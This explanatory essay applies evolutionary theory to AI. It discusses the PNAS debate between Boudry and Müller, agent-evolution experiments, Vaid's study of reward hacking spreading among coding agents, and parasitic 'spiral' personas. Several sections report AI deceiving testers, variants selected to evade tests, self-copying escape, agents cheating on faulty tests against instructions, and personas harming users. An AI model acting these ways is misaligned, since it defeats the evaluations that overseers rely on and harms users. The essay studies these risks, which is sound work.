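Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary in PNAS, and Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They disagree partly about models that anyone can download and alter. Users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants people copy, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

Boudry points out that crops and dogs also came from thousands of breeders who acted separately and often unconsciously. Because those breeders wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. He expects varied demands on AI to make any single outcome, such as selfishness, less likely.

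That is plausible where people's tastes differ, but some selection pressures are common to all users. People can copy an AI system only if they have come across it, so systems that tend to attract attention or win recommendations are copied more in every group of users, even if no one was looking for those traits.

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection happens in stages. A developer may choose a docile model, but platforms then favour variants that hold users' attention, and attackers favour those that help them break into systems. Suppose a developer releases 95 restrained variants for every five pushy ones, and platforms copy each pushy variant four times as often as each restrained one. The pushy share rises from 5% to 17% in one round. If later variants descend from these copies, it reaches 77% after three rounds. To hold it at 5%, the developer would have to remove three-quarters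 of the pushy copies every round.

Boudry accepts that later selection can undo the developer's choice. He compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. This is a reasonable point about blame, but human control of copying gives users little protection when the platform in control profits from harming them. Dog owners have a strong reason to breed gentle dogs because vicious ones bite their own families, whereas a platform that profits from keeping people awake at night doesn't suffer the harm itself.

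### Judging AI by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that breeding can go wrong even when one careful developer controls everything. As systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding the failure. A service with ten million conversations a day would have about 1,000 such failures daily.

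Boudry agrees that developers may not understand what happens inside their systems, but he replies that this was normal for most of the history of breeding. People chose dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich acknowledge that the results were not always safe, since crop breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes. But a company can release a faulty model to millions of users in a day, while a new potato has to be grown for several seasons before many people eat it.

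Deception would make the tests less reliable. A dog can't work out which behaviour will persuade people to breed from it, but a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Boudry and Friederich regard this scenario as circular as an explanation of selfish AI, because a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, and selection has not explained where they came from. A Darwinian explanation would require that slightly more deceptive models leave more descendants over many generations, without developers noticing and selecting against them.

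This is a good objection to a theory of how deception begins, but selection could still act on deceptive variants that arose in some other way. Suppose training produces 1,000 of them, of which 990 are easy to detect and ten are hard. Each round of testing removes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. After three rounds, testing has removed more than 99% of the deceptive variants, but about seven of the eight left are hard to detect. If developers build new models from the survivors, the ability to evade tests can spread, much as resistance spreads among bacteria that survive an antibiotic. The effect disappears if developers retrain every new model thoroughly enough to erase what it inherited.

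Müller and colleagues believe that deception already emerges from training and gives AI leverage over people. Boudry thinks the deception is only apparent, because language models continue whatever kind of text they are given, including stories about rogue machines. He also says that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. He cites rising scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Those scores are ambiguous evidence, since they would also rise if models were getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

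### How close uncontrolled copying is

Müller and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but they think it makes possible a move to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry and Friederich point out that escaped systems would also need a source of variation before natural selection could act on them. Even then, the selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution.

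An escaped system that moved between the computers of unrelated owners would spread horizontally, with no breeder choosing which variants multiplied. If its copies varied and passed on their differences, a transmission-mode argument would apply to it much as it does to a virus. It would face a similar trade-off between copying itself faster and lasting longer on each computer, because an owner whose computer became very slow would probably look for the cause and delete the system.

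Domestication might not keep AI systems under human control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet many have managed to live without people again. Boudry himself expects some AI systems to escape eventually, through accident or malice. Attempts to destroy them would favour the variants that were hardest to eliminate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he takes comfort from the fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that wiped out its only host would have disappeared too, so biologists would be less likely to know about it.

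The two sides also draw different lessons from Covid-19. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from lineages that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how animal viruses could reach humans and could have regulated those routes in advance. They invoked the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answered that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel.

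Boudry differs less from Müller and colleagues in his proposals than in his forecasts. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

### Choosing hens or choosing cages

Breeding doesn't necessarily remove conflict, even when breeders select for something as harmless as egg production. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are the most aggressive. They peck their neighbours' feathers and sometimes kill and eat other hens. A farmer who breeds from the best layers can therefore end up with fewer eggs.

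Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, describe the theory behind this result. An animal's genes affect its own performance and that of its companions, and its total breeding value combines the two:

TBV = A_D + (n − 1)·A_S

A_D is the genetic effect on the animal itself, A_S is the effect on each companion, and n is the size of the group. Suppose being a bully adds 20 eggs a year to a hen's output and reduces each cage-mate's by five. In a cage of 12, her total breeding value is 20 − 11 × 5 = −35.

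Within a mixed cage, each bully lays 25 more eggs than each gentle hen, because she gains 20 and avoids the loss of five that she inflicts on the others. A breeder who picks the best individuals will therefore pick bullies. But if gentle hens living together lay 200 eggs each, a flock of only bullies will lay 165 each. A breeder who compares whole cages will find that the gentlest cages lay the most. In a cage of four, however, a bully's total breeding value is 20 − 3 × 5 = +5, so the breeder gains a little by keeping her. This assumes that she harms each companion equally in small and large groups, whereas Ellen and colleagues think the effect on each companion usually shrinks as groups get larger.

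Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, filled each cage with daughters of one father and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Hens lived about twice as long and laid about 30% more often while alive, so most of the extra eggs came from longer survival. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

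Muir compared these hens with an unselected line, which had a mortality of 9.1% but lived in single cages. The comparison therefore can't rule out that better conditions over the years saved some of the hens in group cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compares the behaviour of both lines in group cages. In cages of 12, the selected hens fought less than the unselected hens, and both fought less than a commercial strain. In contests between two birds, however, the hens of the two lines did not differ, and the selected males were more aggressive than the unselected males.

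The experiment had no line bred from the best individual layers, so it doesn't measure what that choice would have done. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a direct comparison in Japanese quail. Breeders controlled reproduction in two lines and selected both for higher body weight over 23 rounds, while limiting the birds' food. One line, chosen only for the birds' genetic effects on their own weight, got no heavier, and its mortality rose by 0.32 deaths per hatch. The other, chosen for total breeding value, which also includes the birds' genetic effects on each other's weight, gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

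Choosing groups works best under conditions that are rare in nature but that a breeder can arrange. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and the complete removal of groups that fail. Relatedness can also make it safer to choose individuals. If a bully's cage-mates are her sisters, many of them are bullies too, so the trait the breeder needs to eliminate lowers her own output. Ellen and colleagues find that if group members are clones, choosing the best individuals always changes the trait in the intended direction.

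AI developers also have to decide whether to select individual agents or whole teams. If they score agents individually in mixed teams, they may keep agents that do well by using up shared computing time or taking credit for others' work. In a team of identical copies, as in a cage of cloned hens, the harm from this behaviour lowers the copied system's own score, whereas in a team of agents from different companies, as in a cage of unrelated hens, it can fall on other systems.

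The same applies to an AI system and its user. A company that selects tutoring programs by the hours pupils spend on them may favour programs that waste pupils' time. If it selects them by how much pupils know a year later, it judges the pupil and the program together. As with Muir's choice of cages, harm to the pupil then counts against the program that caused it.

### Withholding a model

A developer can also reject a whole model because of how it behaves. A company that cancelled the release of a flagship model because it deceived its testers would be acting much like a breeder who refuses to breed from a dog that bites.

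A developer's decision to cancel a model that failed its tests would show that competition doesn't always force developers to release what they have built. But one case couldn't establish how often developers act this way. It also couldn't establish how many unwanted traits their tests miss, because a model that deceived people but passed the tests would be released as planned.

A company's decision not to release a model doesn't settle whether that model will have descendants. If the company retrains the rejected model and sells the result, the rejected model has a descendant, and any improvement in honesty is directed change. If the company instead builds on an earlier model, the rejected one leaves no descendants, and any improvement is partly due to selection. The outcome for users could be the same in both cases.

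### Measuring an evolutionary loop

Rana and Singh say regulators would find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems hard to apply as it stands. Their letter to PNAS, also from July 2026, proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" of an AI model together with the tools, memory and permissions around it. The assessment would look for five properties, which correspond roughly to the parts of an evolutionary process.

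| Property | Examples | Role in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new instances | An agent starts further agents without a person's approval | Reproduction |
| Lasting traits | Prompts, memories, tools or code carry over | Heredity |
| Ways to change | Rewriting, fine-tuning or merging | Variation |
| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement or survival | Differences in fitness |
| Access to the outside world | Browsers, cloud services or robots | Opportunity to spread |

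Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. The agent has lasting traits and ways to change, but like a single model in gradient training, it is not a population. It would start to become one if it created other agents that inherited its revisions and then multiplied at different rates.

Developers of high-impact systems would have to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, an agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and the developer would have to be able to revoke any variant and pass shutdown tests set in advance. These rules would preserve human control, like a breeder's, over which systems are copied and which are removed.

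The list of properties is less helpful for deciding whether a breeder is in control, because it puts benchmarks, which people set, in the same category as survival, which nobody has to set. A laboratory that automatically tests thousands of prompts and keeps the best could have most of the five properties even though people chose the criterion and could stop the process at any time. The list also covers only whether selection pressure exists and does not measure its strength.

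Rana and Singh's proposal for lineage records could help fill that gap. Developers would keep a history of each system's prompts, memories, tools, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. If the records also included the number of copies of each variant and its score on a test of how it treats users, an auditor could use the Price equation to separate selection for pushy agents from directed change.

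## Experiments with evolving language-model agents

An experimenter who runs evolving programs on one computer can keep every record such an auditor would need, and can also remove selection to see what changes. Evolving software is much older than language models. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray seeded with one 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. Random errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no test for them to pass, so a program became common by leaving more copies.

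Parasites soon evolved. According to an account from the arts festival Ars Electronica, they lacked much of the code for copying and could not replicate alone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that they ran neighbouring programs' code instead. Other programs evolved immunity, parasites evolved ways around it, and hyper-parasites then took over the parasites' processor time. Nobody designed these behaviours, so selection alone can produce exploitation in software. But Ray first had to design a special machine language, because in ordinary machine code almost every random change breaks the program, which leaves selection few working variants.

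### A market for arithmetic answers

Prompts are much less fragile than machine code, because a language model can follow the same instruction in many wordings. Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues used this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026. Their agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each population had 20 agents, which started with different rewordings of one short prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

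An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it was fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers carried no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. The agents received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payment rules.

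These rules put the first agents under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the first agents were right 37% of the time. In the token market, an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens per answer. The first agents wrote about 309, which would bankrupt a typical agent in its fifth round.

After 25 rounds, agents in the accuracy market were right 94% of the time and wrote 443 tokens per answer. Their prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check. Agents in the token market wrote 160 tokens per answer and were right 10% of the time. One of their prompts began "You are a silent calculator".

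Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nothing there penalised it, because language models do long arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Prompts that save tokens therefore also produce mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

### Removing selection

The prompts might have changed like this without any selection. A model that rewrites a short prompt may tend to add detail, and the additions would build up over successive copies even if detailed prompts weren't copied more often. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and were still inherited, but a prompt's content had no effect on how many copies it left. A consistent trend in this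 condition therefore has to come from the rewriting.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%, and token use from 310 to 383. Neither rise is statistically significant with ten runs and a correction for the number of tests, but the rises are large enough to change how the two markets look.

| Trait | Market | Change over 25 rounds | Final difference from neutral | Can selection claim it? |
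|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | +57 points | +27 points | Yes |
| Accuracy | Token | −27 points | −57 points | Yes |
| Tokens per answer | Accuracy | +131 | +60 | Not on this evidence |
| Tokens per answer | Token | −149 | −223 | Yes |

If the neutral trend is real, about half of the gain in the accuracy market could have come from rewriting alone, so comparing only the first and last rounds would overstate selection there. In the token market, rewriting worked against the fall in accuracy, so the same comparison would understate selection.

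Rewriting had about 50 chances to act over a run in the neutral condition but only about 18 in the accuracy market, where an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round. The neutral condition is therefore a demanding comparison for that market, and rewriting's true share of the gain is probably less than half.

The neutral condition also measures drift. By the last round, an average of only 6.7 of its 20 founding prompts still had descendants, so chance had ended two-thirds of the lines. The 5.1 lines that survived in the accuracy market therefore do not by themselves indicate strong selection. Selection is clearer in the token market, where the whole final population descended from one founder in eight of the ten runs. This never happened in the neutral condition.

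So language-model agents can undergo Darwinian selection, and 25 rounds are enough to see it. However, the researchers designed the experiment to produce this result. They tuned the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot, and they compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The setup is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection in an ecosystem, although selection depends on a list of prices rather than a breeder's choices.

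The experiment has no hosts, but we can imagine customers who pay for the answers. In the token market, they would pay full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Prompts passed from agent to agent in the same way in both markets, so the route of copying can't explain why only one population would have served its customers well. The populations diverged because only one market made an agent's survival depend on correct answers.

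### Users who copy successful assistants

Agents in the arithmetic market did not interact, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied assistants whose choices affect other people's assistants. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either collective (for example, altruistic) or selfish. In the public goods game, each player can keep a unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that heavy use can destroy.

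The evolutionary part of the study simulates 512 users, each with one assistant. In every generation the assistants play four games, and each user then looks at one randomly chosen peer. The user adopts that peer's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_peer − π_own)))

where π is a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of selection. The main runs used β = 1, which the researchers call moderate. At this setting a user switches 50% of the time if the peer did equally well, 52.5% of the time if the peer earned 0.1 more, and 47.5% of the time if the peer earned 0.1 less. An assistant with a steady advantage of 0.1 would need roughly 180 generations to go from 1% to 99% of users. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, so even a slight preference had time to take effect. Occasional random changes of model or attitude kept all the variants available.

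The table gives the average over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, on a scale where 0% is the worst total the game allows and 100% the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
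| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

This study can show that selection was at work without a separate neutral run. If payoffs had no influence, the two attitudes would each average half of the users, because random changes favour neither. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the share of collective users fell as selection strength (β) increased, from 23% at β = 0.25 to 11% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 4.

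Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups, the effect that Muir used when he chose whole cages of hens. Groups made up entirely of collective users do very well. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is made up this way, but almost no groups of 64 are. The payoffs of the public goods game probably contribute too, since a player who gives up one unit gets half of it back in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

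Assistants in this model spread only horizontally, from one user to another. A user's setup spread only if it had earned that user more than a peer's had, so selection favoured assistants that put their own user ahead of the others. The simplest transmission-mode argument predicts instead that assistants spreading this way would be free to exploit the users they worked for. Once most assistants favoured their own users, every user was worse off.

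The model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow the process. Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to where such imitation leads, not how fast real users would get there.

### Language models that build their offspring

In both studies, an outside program did the copying. Hintze built language models that do more of the copying themselves by writing out the text "genome" that builds and trains the next model. A sealed environment runs the genome without ever inspecting it.

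For the main test of evolution, Hintze started with a model that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and most errors were fatal. A population of 100 such models then competed under a fixed computing budget. Each model used compute for its own training and the remainder for producing offspring, so models that copied accurately with little compute left the most offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations explain the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of settings. One happened to make the model slightly wider, and the other happened to raise its learning rate. Every working model in the last generation descended from a model with both mutations.

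These replicators evolved without anyone scoring their behaviour, and they became good at copying. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by speed alone. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happens to traits that are not under selection. One genome carried an abridged short story as a comment, and over 300 steps the story lost its title and many of its words. Another carried 100 facts. By the end, 26 of them contained errors and the model could answer questions about 84. A third carried a set of rules for a game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Here Hintze selected for higher game scores, and the lineage reached a perfect set of rules in 107 steps. An AI system's treatment of its users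 would drift like the story if that treatment had no effect on whether the system was copied.

In another design, the models' weights were the genome, and the models copied and mutated them directly. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage built up. Twelve populations survived by disabling mutation. Nearly every working model in these populations wrote two stray characters that turned the rest of the mutation command into a comment. After that, the models copied their weights without changes, so these populations stopped evolving.

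These models all had at most about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze then tried a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is about 500 times larger. The model generated text to train an untrained copy of itself. After two billion tokens and two to three days of computing, the offspring reproduced the genome well but scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent on standard tests. Training a population of 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze did not test the less compute-intensive method of copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy, which is how most of the family trees on Hugging Face grow.

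### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also change without its model being retrained. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved programming agents by letting them edit the software around a fixed model. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change and then tests it.

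The process starts from one simple agent and adds its descendants to an archive. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks a parent from the archive. A higher benchmark score raises an agent's chance of being picked and having more children lowers it, but the chance never reaches zero. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its own score.

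On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, the best agent solved 50% of problems, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the evolved agents had better editing tools and made several attempts at a problem before choosing a solution. The improvements were in the code and were not specific to one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems with the best agent's code, compared with 19% with the original code.

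Zhang and colleagues set the criterion of fitness by choosing the benchmarks and writing the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not alter either. The rule limits how often the most successful agents become parents so that others can too, as a breeder might do to keep a varied stock. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents but warn that if a benchmark ignores safety, repeated rounds could make unsafe behaviour worse.

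It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from selection, because each parent studied its own mistakes and tried to correct them, which is directed change. The two main comparison runs both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent wrote every change. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working version. This second run was close to a neutral condition, since a high score did not earn an agent extra offspring. But it also could not return to older agents, and that option was valuable. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their own parents. A run that kept the archive but picked parents regardless of score would separate the effect of selection from that of the archive.

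Later systems have changed both how parents are chosen and how agents are modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores agents on their whole line of descent. This addresses the problem in Harris's model, where an AI's own success is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

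### Cheating that spreads without selection

Bad behaviour can become common even when nothing reproduces. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, which was labelled as accepted if it had passed the visible tests.

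Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied the behaviour.

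Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was designed to cheat in every round. In the first round after it began, 11% of the other agents cheated. Three rounds later, the share was 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this cheating was not imitation of another cheater. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from zero to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail the test.

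If agents are the hosts and cheating is the symbiont, cheating spread by horizontal transmission. No agents were removed or copied, and the model's weights never changed. Each agent appeared exactly once in the next round, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the whole rise in cheating came from change within agents. Cheating can spread this way without evolving, just as influenza can spread through a school in a week without evolving.

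If an experimenter stopped replacing agents, the prompts in the arithmetic market would stay the same and accuracy would stop rising or falling. Cheating would still spread in the networks as before, because it spread there without replacement. To see whether a behaviour spreading among deployed agents depends on replacement, one could check whether it also spreads among agents that have been running all along.

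A defender of the evolutionary view could count cheats instead of agents, so that a cheat imitated by six agents has six descendants. Vaid has some evidence that cheats differ in how often they are copied. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 trials, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. For selection to work on this difference, the imitations would also have to inherit whatever made the original likely to be copied. The imitators wrote their own code, and Vaid did not test whether their versions were also likely to be copied.

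Cheating also faded quickly. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A single handover removed most of the difference, which leaves little inherited variation for selection to act on.

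### Varying the route of transmission

None of these studies compared one route of transmission with another.

| Study | What passed on | What counted as reproduction | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Machine instructions | A program making a copy, sometimes with a neighbour's code | Parasites used nearby programs |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | System prompt | A rewritten copy of a profitable agent replacing a bankrupt one | Parent to offspring, no hosts |
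| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | A user adopting a peer's choice | Horizontal, between users |
| Hintze | Text genome, or weights | A model producing another that can reproduce | Parent to offspring, no hosts |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's code | An agent writing a modified copy of its code | Parent to offspring, no hosts |
| Vaid | An example of cheating | Nothing | Horizontal, between agents |

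Vaid's handover notes come closest to a second transmission route, since they pass from an agent to its successor. But the successor had a new problem to solve, while teammates saw a cheat for the problem they were working on, so the results don't support a comparison of the two routes.

Researchers have varied the transmission route in software without language models. *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation* (2019) introduced Symbulation, a simulation in which digital hosts and symbionts evolve together. Each organism inherits one number between −1 and 1 that sets how much it gives to or takes from its partner. A host receives 25 units of resources at each step. If it gives a fifth of them (five units) to its symbiont and the symbiont returns two, the simulation multiplies the returned units by five, and the host ends up with 30.

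A host reproduces when it has saved 100 units, and the experimenter sets the probability that its offspring inherits the symbiont. A symbiont with 50 units can also send offspring to a randomly chosen host. The symbiont reaches 50 sooner if it steals from its host. If it gives units to the host instead, the host reproduces sooner, which helps the symbiont only if the host's offspring carry it.

The results broadly match the theory. *Symbulation*, an online guide to the software, reports that more helpful symbionts evolved as the probability of vertical transmission rose. But when host offspring settled next to their parents instead of at random, symbionts became more helpful at low and high rates of vertical transmission and less helpful at intermediate rates. In later experiments, letting several symbionts share a host made cooperation less stable. Extra mutation during horizontal transmission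 could make symbionts more helpful. This might matter for AI if people alter a prompt more when passing it to strangers than when handing it to a successor.

A transmission-mode argument can therefore hold for software as well as for bacteria, at least when the programmer builds in its premises. In Symbulation, offspring inherit their parent's number almost exactly, helpfulness directly affects reproduction, and nobody retrains a symbiont that steals. No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with language models, though the arithmetic market could be adapted for it. Each prompt would need a user whose income depended on its answers. Prompts could then pass either to new businesses that the user founded or to unrelated users. A neutral run of each kind, with prompts copied at random, would show how much they changed through rewriting alone.

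## AI personas that users pass to one another

In the spring of 2025, outside any experiment, people began posting messages that their chatbots had written, and some of these messages could produce a similar character in a stranger's chatbot. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) named these characters spiral personas because they repeatedly wrote about "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Lopez compared the harmful ones to parasites, and other writers then asked whether the biology of parasites could predict how they would change.

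### How the personas arose and travelled

Some cases began with ordinary use of ChatGPT. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a 53-year-old woman who was working on her usual writing when the chatbot told her that she had created a way for it to communicate with her and that she was 42,000 years old. She thought this was crazy, but with repetition it began to feel real.

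Lopez pieced together a common sequence from posts on Reddit, though the order and timing varied a good deal. In April 2025, users reported that their AI had "awakened". In May, they introduced it to others, often with a long manifesto written by the AI, and called themselves and the persona a "dyad". By June, many had started a project on the persona's behalf, such as a forum or a campaign for AI rights. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI text, and users pasted each other's messages into their chatbots so that the personas could converse.

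Two kinds of text carried the personas. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to produce a spiral persona in any chatbot. A spore is a record of a particular persona that lets a user restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

The vast majority of the cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update by Lopez, users then moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and other ChatGPT models. Lopez found only a few cases that did not seem to involve ChatGPT, including one in which the user had apparently used only DeepSeek.

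Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand and had recorded 115 cases by September 2025. From these, Lopez estimated a total of 2,000 to 10,000 cases, but had little confidence in the figure. Full transcripts were rare, so Lopez usually couldn't see how a persona had begun. The method also misses anyone who talked to a persona but never posted about it.

The evidence on harm is similarly limited. Lopez judged that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. When a reader questioned whether most were harmful, Lopez conceded that the claim might be overstated and revised the essay.

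### Four routes and the harm each should favour

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) applies a transmission-mode argument to these cases. Douglas treats the pattern of text, rather than the persona, as the parasite. A pattern might spread because its personas express distress about being shut down, which moves people to act whether or not the personas feel any. Douglas distinguishes four routes of transmission.

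| Route | How the pattern continues or spreads | Harm that selection should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Private relationship | The user returns to the persona for weeks or months | Low, because a user in hospital stops returning |
| Public promotion | The user posts seeds and sets up forums | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
| Training data | Developers train a later model on text the user uploaded | Highest of the routes that need a user, because the text outlasts the user's involvement |
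| AI to AI | One model passes the pattern to another | No limit, because copying no longer depends on people |

Suppose a user stays with a mild persona for 300 days, with one new conversation a day and one public post a month. Another user stays with an intense persona for 20 days, but with five conversations and five posts a day. The mild persona produces 300 conversations and about ten posts, and the intense one produces 100 of each. The mild persona therefore does three times as well if the pattern continues through conversations, but the intense one does ten times as well if the pattern spreads through posts.

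This reversal depends on the virulence trade-off, and occurs only if the intense persona wears out its user sooner. If it could keep a user for 300 days too, it would do better on both routes.

None of the four routes is vertical transmission in the biological sense, since users do not pass the persona to their children. In a private relationship, the persona does not reach a new person, so if the user is the host, it persists without being transmitted. We could instead treat each conversation as a host and the next conversation as its offspring. Selection would then favour whatever keeps the conversations going, whether or not that benefits the user. Douglas recognises this danger and describes a persona that makes its user as devoted as possible without quite destroying the user's ability to function.

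The predictions for the other routes are also less firm than they appear in the table. A visibly unwell person may persuade fewer people, but Douglas points out that a breakdown also attracts attention, so public promotion could favour more harm or less. When copying does not depend on people, selection favours neither sparing nor harming them. Douglas leaves the outcome open but notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

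Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave personas a channel of this last kind. People could read the site but not post on it. Michigan Public's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) describes bots there that acted as though they had faith or felt melancholy. According to Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform*, one of the agents' first actions was to write religious doctrines, including a "Crustafarian" version of Genesis that begins with a prompt. This shows that religious themes can appear among agents without a human promoting them, but not that these doctrines descended from spiral personas or harmed anyone.

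### Descent or separate origin

A transmission-mode argument applies only if copies descend from earlier copies, and many spiral personas may not have descended from an earlier one. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with someone else's seed. But CivAI reports that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. Some users were upset to find what they took to be their own insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they had not knowingly copied those insights.

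The posts also seem to have reached few people. In a comment on the original essay, Lopez described forums with about ten subscribers, where only the founder posted and most users cared mainly about their own AI. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that many accounts drew little or no response.

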